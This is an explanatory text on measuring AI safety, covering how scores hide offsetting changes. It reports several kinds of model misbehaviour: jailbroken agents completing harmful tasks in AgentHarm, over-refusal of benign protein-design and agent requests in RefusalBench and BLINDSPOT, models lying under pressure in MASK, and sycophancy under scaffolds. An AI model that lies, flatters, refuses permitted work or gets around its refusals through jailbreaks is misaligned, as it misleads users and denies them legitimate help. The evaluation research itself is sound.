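They also measured the effect of a *jailbreak*, a prompt or other method that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. For comparison, they wrote a similar harmless version of every harmful task.

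| Model | Refusal rate | Harm score | Harm score among non-refusals | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct request | 85.2% | 13.5% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreak | 16.7% | 68.7% | 81.9% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, direct request | 48.9% | 48.4% | | |
| GPT-4o, jailbreak | 13.6% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low harm score on direct requests came almost entirely from refusals. Once the jailbreak removed most of them, the agent performed about as well on the harmful tasks as on the harmless ones. A model that refused less but couldn't do the tasks might also score 13.5%, but jailbreaking it would gain an attacker very little.

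### When a jailbreak makes the answers worse

Andriushchenko and colleagues included the third figure because jailbroken models may answer badly. They cite the 2024 StrongREJECT paper by Alexandra Souly and other researchers, which found that a range of jailbreaks also reduced models' capabilities. This loss of quality is known as the *jailbreak tax*. An evaluator who counts every non-refusal as a success will overstate what the attacker gains.

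The tax can fully offset a rise in compliance. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests and succeeds at 80% of those, for a harm rate of 16%. A jailbreak gets it to answer 80%, but the answers are worse and only 20% of them succeed, so the harm rate is still 16%. A test of refusals would show that the safeguard had largely collapsed, while a test of harm would show no change. Both results would be correct, but the second would be a poor forecast, because the low quality comes from this particular jailbreak, and another might get past the refusals with less loss of quality.

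The AgentHarm results are an example of a small tax. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 81.9% and 82% leave almost no room for one, at least on these fairly easy tasks. GPT-4o scored about six points lower on the harmful tasks than on the harmless ones, which could be a small tax. But Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o sometimes softened a task instead of refusing it, for instance by writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the user had asked for one that encouraged it. If the grader didn't count such answers as refusals, they would lower the score among non-refusals even though the model was able to do the task.

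### When refusals change which requests count

When a model's refusals change, its success rate among answered requests can change even if its ability doesn't, because the new set of answered requests may be easier or harder than the old one.

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. The model would succeed at 90% of the 50 easy ones and 30% of the 50 hard ones. The old version answers everything, so it succeeds at 45 + 15 = 60 of the 100. The new version has the same ability but refuses 40 of the hard requests. It answers 50 easy and 10 hard ones, and succeeds at 45 + 3 = 48 of those 60.

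| Version | Answered | Successes | Success among answered | Success if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| New, same ability | 60 | 48 | 80% | 60% |
| New, ability reduced by a quarter | 60 | 36 | 60% | 45% |

In the second row, success among answered requests rises by 20 points, although the model hasn't become more capable. Someone watching for dangerous capabilities would raise a false alarm. In the third row, the new version succeeds a quarter less often on every kind of request, but the easier mix exactly offsets that loss, so the conditional score stays at 60%.

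If the new version instead refused mostly easy requests, its success rate on the requests it answered would fall, which could hide a real gain in ability. The running example has the same problem, because the 80% success rate might not apply to the requests that the model refused.

GPT-4o's results in AgentHarm may contain some selection of this kind. On direct requests, it had a harm score of 48.4% and didn't refuse 51.1% of the tasks, so its score among non-refusals was at most about 95%. With the jailbreak, it answered 86% of the tasks and scored 84% among non-refusals. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4o may have answered mostly the tasks it was good at, or the jailbreak may have made its answers worse. The difference could also come from partial credit, because an agent could complete some steps before it refused. If the refused direct requests earned about 11% on average, the score among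 non-refusals would have been 84% in both conditions. These figures alone can't separate the three explanations.

Other conditional scores have the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues left out replies that were malformed or had no real content, because they couldn't classify them as resistance or success. This exclusion is reasonable for a single agent, but an update that reduces malformed replies adds cases to the score. In the attack chain, the rate of completion after diversion counts only attacks that diverted the agent. If a safer version is diverted only by simple attacks, it may complete a larger share of them without becoming more skilled.

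### Matched harmless tasks and a fixed set of requests

One remedy is to measure ability on harmless tasks that need the same skills. For example, AgentHarm pairs ordering a fake passport with finding the official consular website and reporting a lost passport by email. Both tasks require searching, using a web page and sending a message to the right address. The models almost never refused the harmless versions. In the worked example, well-matched harmless tasks would give scores of 60% for the old version, 60% for the new version with the same ability and 45% for the less able new version.

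The harmless task has to match the harmful one closely. An official consulate may be easier to find than a forger, and some dangerous skills have no good harmless equivalent. A score of 82% on harmless tasks also doesn't mean the agent would succeed 82% of the time at a harder kind of crime. The policies used by Schmotz and colleagues give a closer match because they change just whether an action is allowed. This works only for actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as copying files to a server.

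A second remedy is to compare versions on a fixed set of requests that they all attempt. In the worked example, the old and new versions both answer the same 60 requests. The old version succeeds at 48 of them, or 80%. The new version also succeeds at 48 if its ability is unchanged, but at only 36, or 60%, if it is less able, a visible drop of a quarter.

This comparison excludes the 40 hard requests that the new version refuses, where a gain in dangerous ability might matter most. The shared set also shrinks with each stricter version. Models may refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next, so evaluators need several runs to establish which requests belong in the set. Testing a helpful-only version of each model avoids most of these problems, because it can attempt the full list.

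Even when no model refuses, evaluators should check that every version was tested on the same items. Sun and Zhang's percentages fit 36 episodes for GPT-6 Astra at low and medium effort but only 35 at high effort, a difference they don't explain. If the missing episode had been a failed attempt, the high-effort rate would have been 92% instead of 94%. That matters little here, but one missing task could account for an entire two-point gap between closely matched models.

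## Knowledge, honesty and refusal in one score

A model may also decline to answer because it doesn't know. On a test of factual questions, each reply is right, wrong or an *abstention*, such as "I don't know". Most tests report only accuracy, the share of replies that are right. Accuracy can stay the same while abstentions replace wrong answers, or the other way round.

### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

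OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older model's accuracy is two points higher, so a reader who saw only that score would rank it slightly above the newer one. But it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

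Accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the success rate on those questions. The newer model answered a smaller share with a higher success rate, but both changes may have come from skipping questions it would have got wrong. If it had guessed at those questions and got one in 25 right, its accuracy would have been 24%, the same as the older model's. In that case the two models would know about the same amount and differ only in how readily they guess. That difference barely affects accuracy, so the score would be masking a single change, not two that offset each other.

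If the newer model could have correctly answered ten of the 52 questions it skipped in every 100, answering them would have raised its accuracy to 32%. In that case, it would be able to answer more questions correctly than the older model, but skipping questions would have offset that gain in its score. An evaluator could check this by prompting both models for their best guess on every question.

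OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer thinking, left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help models recognise what they don't know. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, abstained on only 1% of questions, so reasoning ability alone doesn't explain the caution.

OpenAI blames scoring for part of the problem. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always earns nothing. OpenAI therefore recommends penalising confident errors more than uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention earns zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth

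*p* − λ(1 − *p*),

so guessing pays only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty, any guess pays. With λ = 1, the model needs to be more than 50% sure, and with λ = 3, more than 75%.

At λ = 1, the older model scores 24 − 75 = −51 and the newer one 22 − 26 = −4. The newer model would score higher even if a wrong answer subtracted only 5% of what a right answer adds.

A score that penalizes wrong answers can still hide a trade-off. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also hallucinated factual claims slightly more. If both results come from the same questions, Opus 5 must have abstained less. At λ = 1, the score would stay the same if right and wrong answers each rose by five points, so the reader would again need the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

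### What a model believes and what it says

A wrong answer can be a mistake or a lie. Suppose one model believes the truth on 60% of questions and states its belief 80% of the time. Its successor believes the truth on 80% of questions and states its belief 60% of the time. If knowledge and honesty are independent, each model knowingly tells the truth on 48% of questions. The successor knows more, but it contradicts its own beliefs 40% of the time instead of 20%.

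Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure the two components separately. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model neutral questions about the proposition to find out what it believes. They ask directly three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
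2. They give it a *pressure prompt*, a realistic task in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement.
3. A second language model identifies what each reply claims about the proposition, and a program compares the claims.

MASK counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. It measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but inaccurate. On a yes-or-no question, a model that lies about a mistaken belief says something true, but MASK still counts the statement as a lie.

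Among the ten models in the paper's main table, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that rewarded true statements under pressure would have combined accuracy, which tended to rise with training compute, and honesty, which tended to fall.

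The negative correlation doesn't mean that scale itself makes models lie, because developers of larger models also make different choices in later training. Ren and colleagues think such choices probably explain the better honesty scores. An Alignment Forum post about the paper, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, reports two ways of improving honesty without teaching models more facts. A system prompt telling models to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and changing the models' internal activations to favour honesty improved it by about 14% in some cases.

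MASK's automated verdict agreed with the researchers' manual labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150 examples, so the measurement has some error. MASK also relies on scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking each reply for intent to deceive.

### When evasion raises the honesty score

The published honesty score is one minus the lying rate, so it gives full credit for evasive replies and for cases where the model has no consistent belief. In the original tests, none of the models shown in the paper was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, so at least 27% of its cases were neither honest statements nor lies.

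Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, had a top score of 96.1 in September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scored 95.3. Scale AI says that about 25–35% of replies, depending on the model, were evasive or had no clear belief behind them. If the leading models are in that range, they stated their beliefs openly in about 60–70% of cases.

*Smarter Models Lie Less*, an online post about these results, objects that such a score could reward models for becoming more evasive or less consistent. Suppose a model's honest statements fall from 50% to 35% and its evasions rise from 20% to 35%, while its lies stay at 30%. Its honesty score is 70 both times. The score has the same weakness as the harmless rate for phone agents, which stayed level when safe choices turned into failures to act.

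The post's preferred measure for ranking models, their rate of honest statements, also has a drawback. Some of the pressure prompts are direct requests for disinformation, and a model that declines to write it may be doing what its developer wants. That justification doesn't apply to an evasive answer to a sincere question. Publishing the three shares for each type of scenario would let readers judge these cases separately.

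Later Claude models also score close to the maximum. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The finding that larger models are no more honest therefore describes models from early 2025 and may not hold for current ones. Comparisons across versions of the test need care, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 72.0 in the paper but 61.4 on the private leaderboard, a larger gap than the one between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

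### Correlating safety scores with capability

MASK separates knowledge from honesty within one test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, describes a way to check any safety benchmark, by measuring how closely its scores follow general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. They then calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capability score is

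*K*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ.

This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability and safety scores, reversing the safety scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. Two capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. MT-Bench, on which a language model grades conversations by standards close to human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.787. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, correlated with it at 0.621. Both have served as measures of alignment, but a developer could raise either score just by training a more capable model.

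A high correlation is therefore a useful warning. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because capability may have no influence on the score or may influence it in two opposing ways. Suppose a safety score *S* is a model's skill at recognising harmful requests, *R*, minus its skill at carrying them out, *W*. Both skills grow with capability:

*R* = *K* + ε₁

*W* = *K* + ε₂

*S* = *R* − *W* = ε₁ − ε₂

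If *K* and the two independent noise terms have the same variance, each skill has a correlation of about 0.7 with capability, but the safety score has none. By the 0.40 standard, the benchmark would look independent of capability, even though both of its components depend strongly on capability. Correlating each component with capability separately would show this.

A factor's effect on a score can also reverse as the factor increases. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, larger models at first scored worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often, but still larger models scored better. In a sample that covered both stages equally, the correlation between size and score could be near zero even though size mattered throughout, while a plot of the scores against size would show the curve.

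With only 26 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. A low correlation doesn't establish that capability is irrelevant to what a benchmark measures or, as Ren and colleagues note, that the benchmark is good.

### Refusals as signal detection

A refusal score can combine two abilities in a similar way. *Signal detection theory*, a method from the study of perception, separately measures how well someone can tell two things apart and how readily they report one of them. Applied to refusals, it assumes that each request gives the model some evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the *criterion*.

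The *hit rate H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the *false-alarm rate F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the distance between their averages in standard deviations is the *sensitivity*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.84) is about 1, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The criterion is at −*z*(*F*), measured from the average harmless request.

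| Version | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 1 |
| New | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The new version is only half as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With the old criterion, its hit rate would have dropped from 0.84 to 0.50. But it also refuses on less evidence, which brings the hit rate back to 0.84. The two changes offset each other exactly in *H*, so a test made up only of harmful requests would show no difference. The model now refuses half of harmless requests instead of one in six, which the users making them would notice.

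The false-alarm rate would also have risen from 0.16 to 0.50 if the model had kept its sensitivity of 2 and only become stricter, but its hit rate would then have risen to 0.98. An evaluator needs both rates to tell the two cases apart.

### The same hit rate and more false alarms

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biological research requests in May 2026. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, and the prompts in each group give the same protein-design task with different targets. The *benign* target is a human protein with no safety flag, the *borderline* one comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the *dual-use* one is a toxin or comes from an especially dangerous or tightly regulated organism. Each model answered every prompt five times.

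The researchers summarised each model with *Youden's J*, which is *H* − *F*. They counted refusals of dual-use prompts as hits and refusals of benign prompts as false alarms. A model that refuses everything gets a *J* of zero, as does one that refuses nothing.

| Model | Benign refused (*F*) | Dual-use refused (*H*) | All prompts refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
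| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models but hardly distinguished between the groups. The comparison between Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 is close to the worked example, because their hit rates are only six points apart but their sensitivities are about 2.8 and 1.0.

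From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the hit rate stayed at 100% while the false-alarm rate more than doubled, so *J* fell by 65%. Taking the majority result across the five runs for each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. In the detailed results, 21 of the 23 are benign and two are borderline, although the paper's discussion describes all 23 as benign. The figure of 21 fits the rates better, since 21 of the 47 benign prompts is 45%, close to the 43-point rise in the benign refusal rate.

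Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, and it clearly is one for a researcher who works on human proteins. But it doesn't show that the model became worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. The hit rate was already at its ceiling, where *z*(*H*) is infinite and *d*′ can't be calculated. A constant sensitivity of 4 would fit both versions, because it would give hit rates above 99.9% at either false-alarm rate. A stricter criterion could therefore explain the whole fall in *J*, though sensitivity could also have fallen without noticeably lowering the hit rate. The flat dual-use rate is a case of masking by a ceiling, and the data don't establish any offsetting.

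The borderline prompts are too narrow a basis for a general claim about sensitivity. Opus 4.6 refused 91.5% of them and Opus 4.7 refused 96.2%. If we count these refusals as hits, sensitivity falls from about 1.8 to about 1.0. But Anthropic's models refused every borderline prompt in seven of the eight subject areas, and all the prompts they answered were among five about writing code. Harmful prompts that are harder to recognise, in every subject area, would give a better test.

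Outside testers also can't tell which part of the service became stricter. Anthropic's models cited safety policy in 99.8% of their refusals, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a few standard refusal messages rather than case-by-case reasoning. They attribute the high refusal rates to Anthropic's whole access path, which may include filters as well as the model. If the service added a filter like the one that caused the empty replies from Opus 4.8, the model itself could be just as sensitive as its predecessor.

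According to the July 2026 card, Opus 5 refuses harmless requests at among the lowest rates of any recent model, from Anthropic or elsewhere, and consistently responds safely to single harmful requests. These results cover both sides of the trade-off, but only for requests in general. Anthropic still runs real-time filters on the model for chemical and biological risks, so refusals could be frequent in protein design despite the low overall rate. Repeating RefusalBench on Opus 5 would show whether they are.

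*J* also depends on which requests a model is expected to refuse. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so some experts would want a model to answer them. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts that openly ask for something harmful. With these as the harmful group, Gemini 3.1 Pro's *J* rises from 0.132 to 0.922, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.379 to 0.064. Gemini usually refused open requests for harm but rarely refused the dual-use prompts outright. It gave partial help on 64% of those, which a count of refusals leaves out.

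### Agents that can act, refuse or fail

Evaluations of agents need the same two rates for actions. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models as tool-using agents in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. It distinguishes completing a permitted task, refusing a forbidden one, carrying out a forbidden one and refusing a permitted one. A fifth category covers runs that end without a clear outcome because a tool or the test environment failed, so that these runs don't count as safe behaviour.

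In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe completion rate of 4% and an over-refusal rate of 17%. GPT-4o had a much higher unsafe completion rate, 22%, but almost the same over-refusal rate, 16%. Llama 3.3 70B had an unsafe completion rate of 7% and an over-refusal rate of 10%. Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Llama on unsafe completions but worse on over-refusal, so an evaluator who looked at only one rate could rank either model ahead of the other.

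Llama's good result is surprising because it refused only one of 75 attempts with the openly harmful biology prompts in RefusalBench. The agent scenarios, however, come from areas such as finance and office work, and have explicit rules about what the agent may do. A model's sensitivity and criterion can therefore differ between subjects, and we can't use Asif and colleagues' figures to predict how Llama would handle a request about toxins.

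## Opposite changes lost in an average

Developers often put a model inside a *scaffold*, software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or splits up its work. Most safety benchmarks test the model without one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether the scores still hold inside a scaffold. One scaffold hardly changed the average rate of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but it made one model much more sycophantic and another much less.

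### Six models in four configurations

Gringras tested DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in the versions available in February 2026. There were four benchmarks:

- BBQ, with 800 questions about social bias
- TruthfulQA, with 817 questions about common misconceptions
- XSTest and OR-Bench, with 500 requests that a model should either answer or refuse
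- 500 sycophancy questions, in which a user's stated views put pressure on the model to choose a particular answer.

Each model answered the same items in four configurations. In the *direct* configuration, it received only the question. In *ReAct*, it could reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator. In *multi-agent*, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. In *map-reduce*, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each one separately and combined the results.

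This produced 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers that mistakenly came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover only five models. The table gives the share of non-sycophantic answers.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
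| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Map-reduce raised the overall rate by only 0.4 points, because a large gain for Llama 4 offset a large loss for Opus 4.6. An earlier forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, included the mistaken Gemini answers and reported average gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points for all three scaffolds. Its map-reduce figures for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 were the same as in the revised paper.

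### Testing whether the models respond alike

Differences between AI models could be due to chance, so Gringras ran an *interaction test*. The test starts with a statistical model in which each scaffold multiplies the odds of a non-sycophantic answer by the same factor for every AI model, then adds terms that let the factor vary between AI models. With five AI models, and three scaffolds to compare with the direct configuration, this takes (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra terms. If all 12 were zero, the test statistic would average about 12, and the probability of a value as high as the observed 183.9 would be below 10⁻³².

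An interaction test shows only that a scaffold's effects differ between models. It would also be significant if the scaffold helped one model by 5 points and another by 25. To show that the effects go in opposite directions, we need each model's separate result. Opus 4.6's odds of a non-sycophantic answer fell by half, while Llama 4's more than tripled. With about 500 questions per model, both changes are more than five times their standard errors.

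Some of Opus 4.6's decline may be a formatting problem. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if the software could not identify which option the model had chosen. This happened with 5.7% of Opus 4.6's map-reduce answers across the three multiple-choice benchmarks. Leaving out unreadable answers reduces its loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. Those figures combine the benchmarks, so we can't use them to work out how much of the 16.8-point fall on sycophancy is due to formatting.

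### Missing answer options

Map-reduce also lowered the average safety score across all four benchmarks, from 75.9% to 68.6%. To find out why, Gringras recorded what the model received at each step. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 recorded inputs to the step that splits the question, but in none of the 150 inputs for the first sub-question, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The model therefore usually answered the sub-questions without seeing the options, then had to pick one in the final step, when it saw the whole question again.

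Gringras then put the options back into every sub-question for 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

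Restoring the options recovered 40–91% of the loss for four of the models but none of it for Llama 4. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from how the scaffold changed the test.

Missing answer options probably don't explain the sycophancy results. Gringras didn't restore the options for those questions, but in a separate experiment without answer options, all five models gave more non-sycophantic answers to 70 sycophancy questions. Opus 4.6 gained the most, 32.9 points. If missing options were the only cause, map-reduce should have helped Opus 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because a language model graded the open answers and the final map-reduce step still shows the options.

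Another possible cause is what the models wrote in their sub-questions. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Llama 4. When Opus 4.6 mentioned them, 18.7% of its answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. But the questions that lead a model to mention these details may also be the ones on which it would agree with the user anyway. An experiment that removed the details from the sub-questions could separate the two explanations.

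Gringras acknowledges other limits. Opus 4.6 was the main tool for building the test software, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. The scaffolds are simple versions with their own internal prompts, so another map-reduce system could behave differently. The benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal, but not dangerous capabilities.

### Equivalence within two points

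A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. An equivalence test instead looks for positive evidence that the difference is small. Gringras fixed a margin of two percentage points in advance and used *two one-sided tests*, known as TOST. If Δ is the true change in the score, the two tests try to reject

Δ ≤ −2 and Δ ≥ +2.

The scores count as equivalent if both tests succeed at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −2 and +2. The results for sycophancy, averaged over the five models, were as follows.

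| Scaffold | Change (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +0.28 | −1.13 to +1.70 | Yes |
| Multi-agent | +2.06 | +0.85 to +3.31 | No |
| Map-reduce | +0.24 | −1.54 to +2.07 | No |

ReAct passed even though DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 6.8 points, because the other four models' scores fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Map-reduce failed by less than a tenth of a point. With a fifth more questions, its interval would probably have been narrow enough to pass, even if Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 had still moved 35.6 points apart. The test applies only to the average, and more data make the average more precise without reducing the differences between models.

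We also can't infer much from these intervals about a model outside the study, because Gringras calculated them by resampling the questions while keeping the same models. If we instead treat the five models as a sample of all models, their changes under map-reduce have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the 90% interval for the average change runs from about −12 to +13. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer with a sixth model can't assume that map-reduce will leave its sycophancy unchanged.

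An average over several benchmarks can also hide opposite changes. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the average score across all four benchmarks by 0.8 points and passed the equivalence test. But it lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points, while raising TruthfulQA by 4.1 and sycophancy resistance by 2.1. A company mainly concerned with social bias would want to know about the drop on BBQ.

### Flips and McNemar's test

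Changes can also cancel within one model and one benchmark. A *flip* is a test item whose result changes between two versions of a model. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 items, with these results.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 720 | 80 |
| Old version unsafe | 80 | 120 |

Both versions are safe on 800 items, although 160 results have changed. The usual test for paired results like these is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the flips. If *b* items become safe and *c* become unsafe, the test statistic is

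(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (80 − 80)²/160 = 0.

If 100 items had become safe and 60 unsafe, the statistic would have been 10, strong evidence of a net change. McNemar's test checks whether flips in the two directions are equally common, so zero is the correct result here. But the statistic would also be zero if only one item had flipped each way, and it would be undefined if none had.

Gringras's sycophancy data show almost the same pattern. Across 2,473 pairs comparing the direct configuration with map-reduce, 336 answers became non-sycophantic and 330 became sycophantic. The statistic is 36/666, or about 0.05. About 27% of the answers flipped, but the net change was only 0.24 percentage points.

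Frequent flips also make it harder to show that a single model's score has stayed the same. If a fifth of the answers flip, half in each direction, the 90% interval for the net change on 500 questions is about ±3.3 points. An equivalence test with a two-point margin would need at least 1,350 questions to be able to pass, and several times as many to have a good chance of passing.

### Comparing flips with a rerun

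Some flips would occur even if the developer changed nothing, because most models' outputs are partly random. Evaluators also have to run each version twice to find out how many flips an update caused.

Let *p*ᵢ be the old version's chance of a safe answer to item *i*, and *q*ᵢ the new version's chance. If the runs are independent, the chances of a flip on that item are:

- 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) between two runs of the old version
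- 2*q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) between two runs of the new version
- *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) between the old version and the new one.

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)². The excess flip rate is therefore the average squared change in the chance of a safe answer.

In the example of 1,000 items, 16% of the items flip between versions. If each version also flips on 15% of items when rerun, the excess is 1%, which corresponds to a typical change of 10 points in the chance of a safe answer (√0.01 = 0.10). If each version flips on only 2% when rerun, the excess is 14% and the typical change is about 37 points. Both versions need to be rerun because the new one may be less consistent than the old one.

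Even with random sampling turned off, results can depend on the software that runs the model, on restarts and on which requests the computer processes together, so a comparison is still needed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper about small decision models, describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those that such causes produce. Turning off sampling can also make a tiny change look large. If a model always gives its most likely answer, the result flips when the probability of the safe answer falls from 51% to 49%, a difference users would hardly notice with sampling.

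### Flips after compression

Much of the research on flips concerns *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization methods on seven question-answering tests. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original models', but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

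The two kinds of flip nearly balance, even though there are more ways to get a question wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so quantization changes those more easily. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of right answers changed and 13.2% of wrong ones did. If such a model starts with 60% accuracy on four-option questions, it loses 3.0 points from right answers that change. The wrong answers that change make up 5.3% of all questions, and if a third of them become right, the model gains 1.8 points, for a net loss of 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third become right, which would make the loss smaller.

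These were tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in tests of social bias, using 50 quantized versions of ten models. Even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly, 13–14% of answers flipped on BBQ and on a test of word associations, and 21% flipped on a test with longer conversations. Answers flipped 10–20% of the time on most tests when the original model was very uncertain about them, but rarely flipped when it was confident.

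The models always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling doesn't explain these flips. Many of the flips could still reflect small shifts between almost equally likely answers. The 21% also depends on an automated classifier, which often reported changes that weren't real on two other tests of written answers. The BBQ figure doesn't have this weakness, because the models chose their answers from a fixed list.

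### Signed bias scores

A bias score can be positive when a model's answers put a group at a disadvantage and negative when they favour it. Suppose the old version of a model scores 0 for each of two groups, and the new version scores +0.30 for one and −0.30 for the other. The average is 0 for both versions, although the new one puts the first group at a disadvantage and favours the second.

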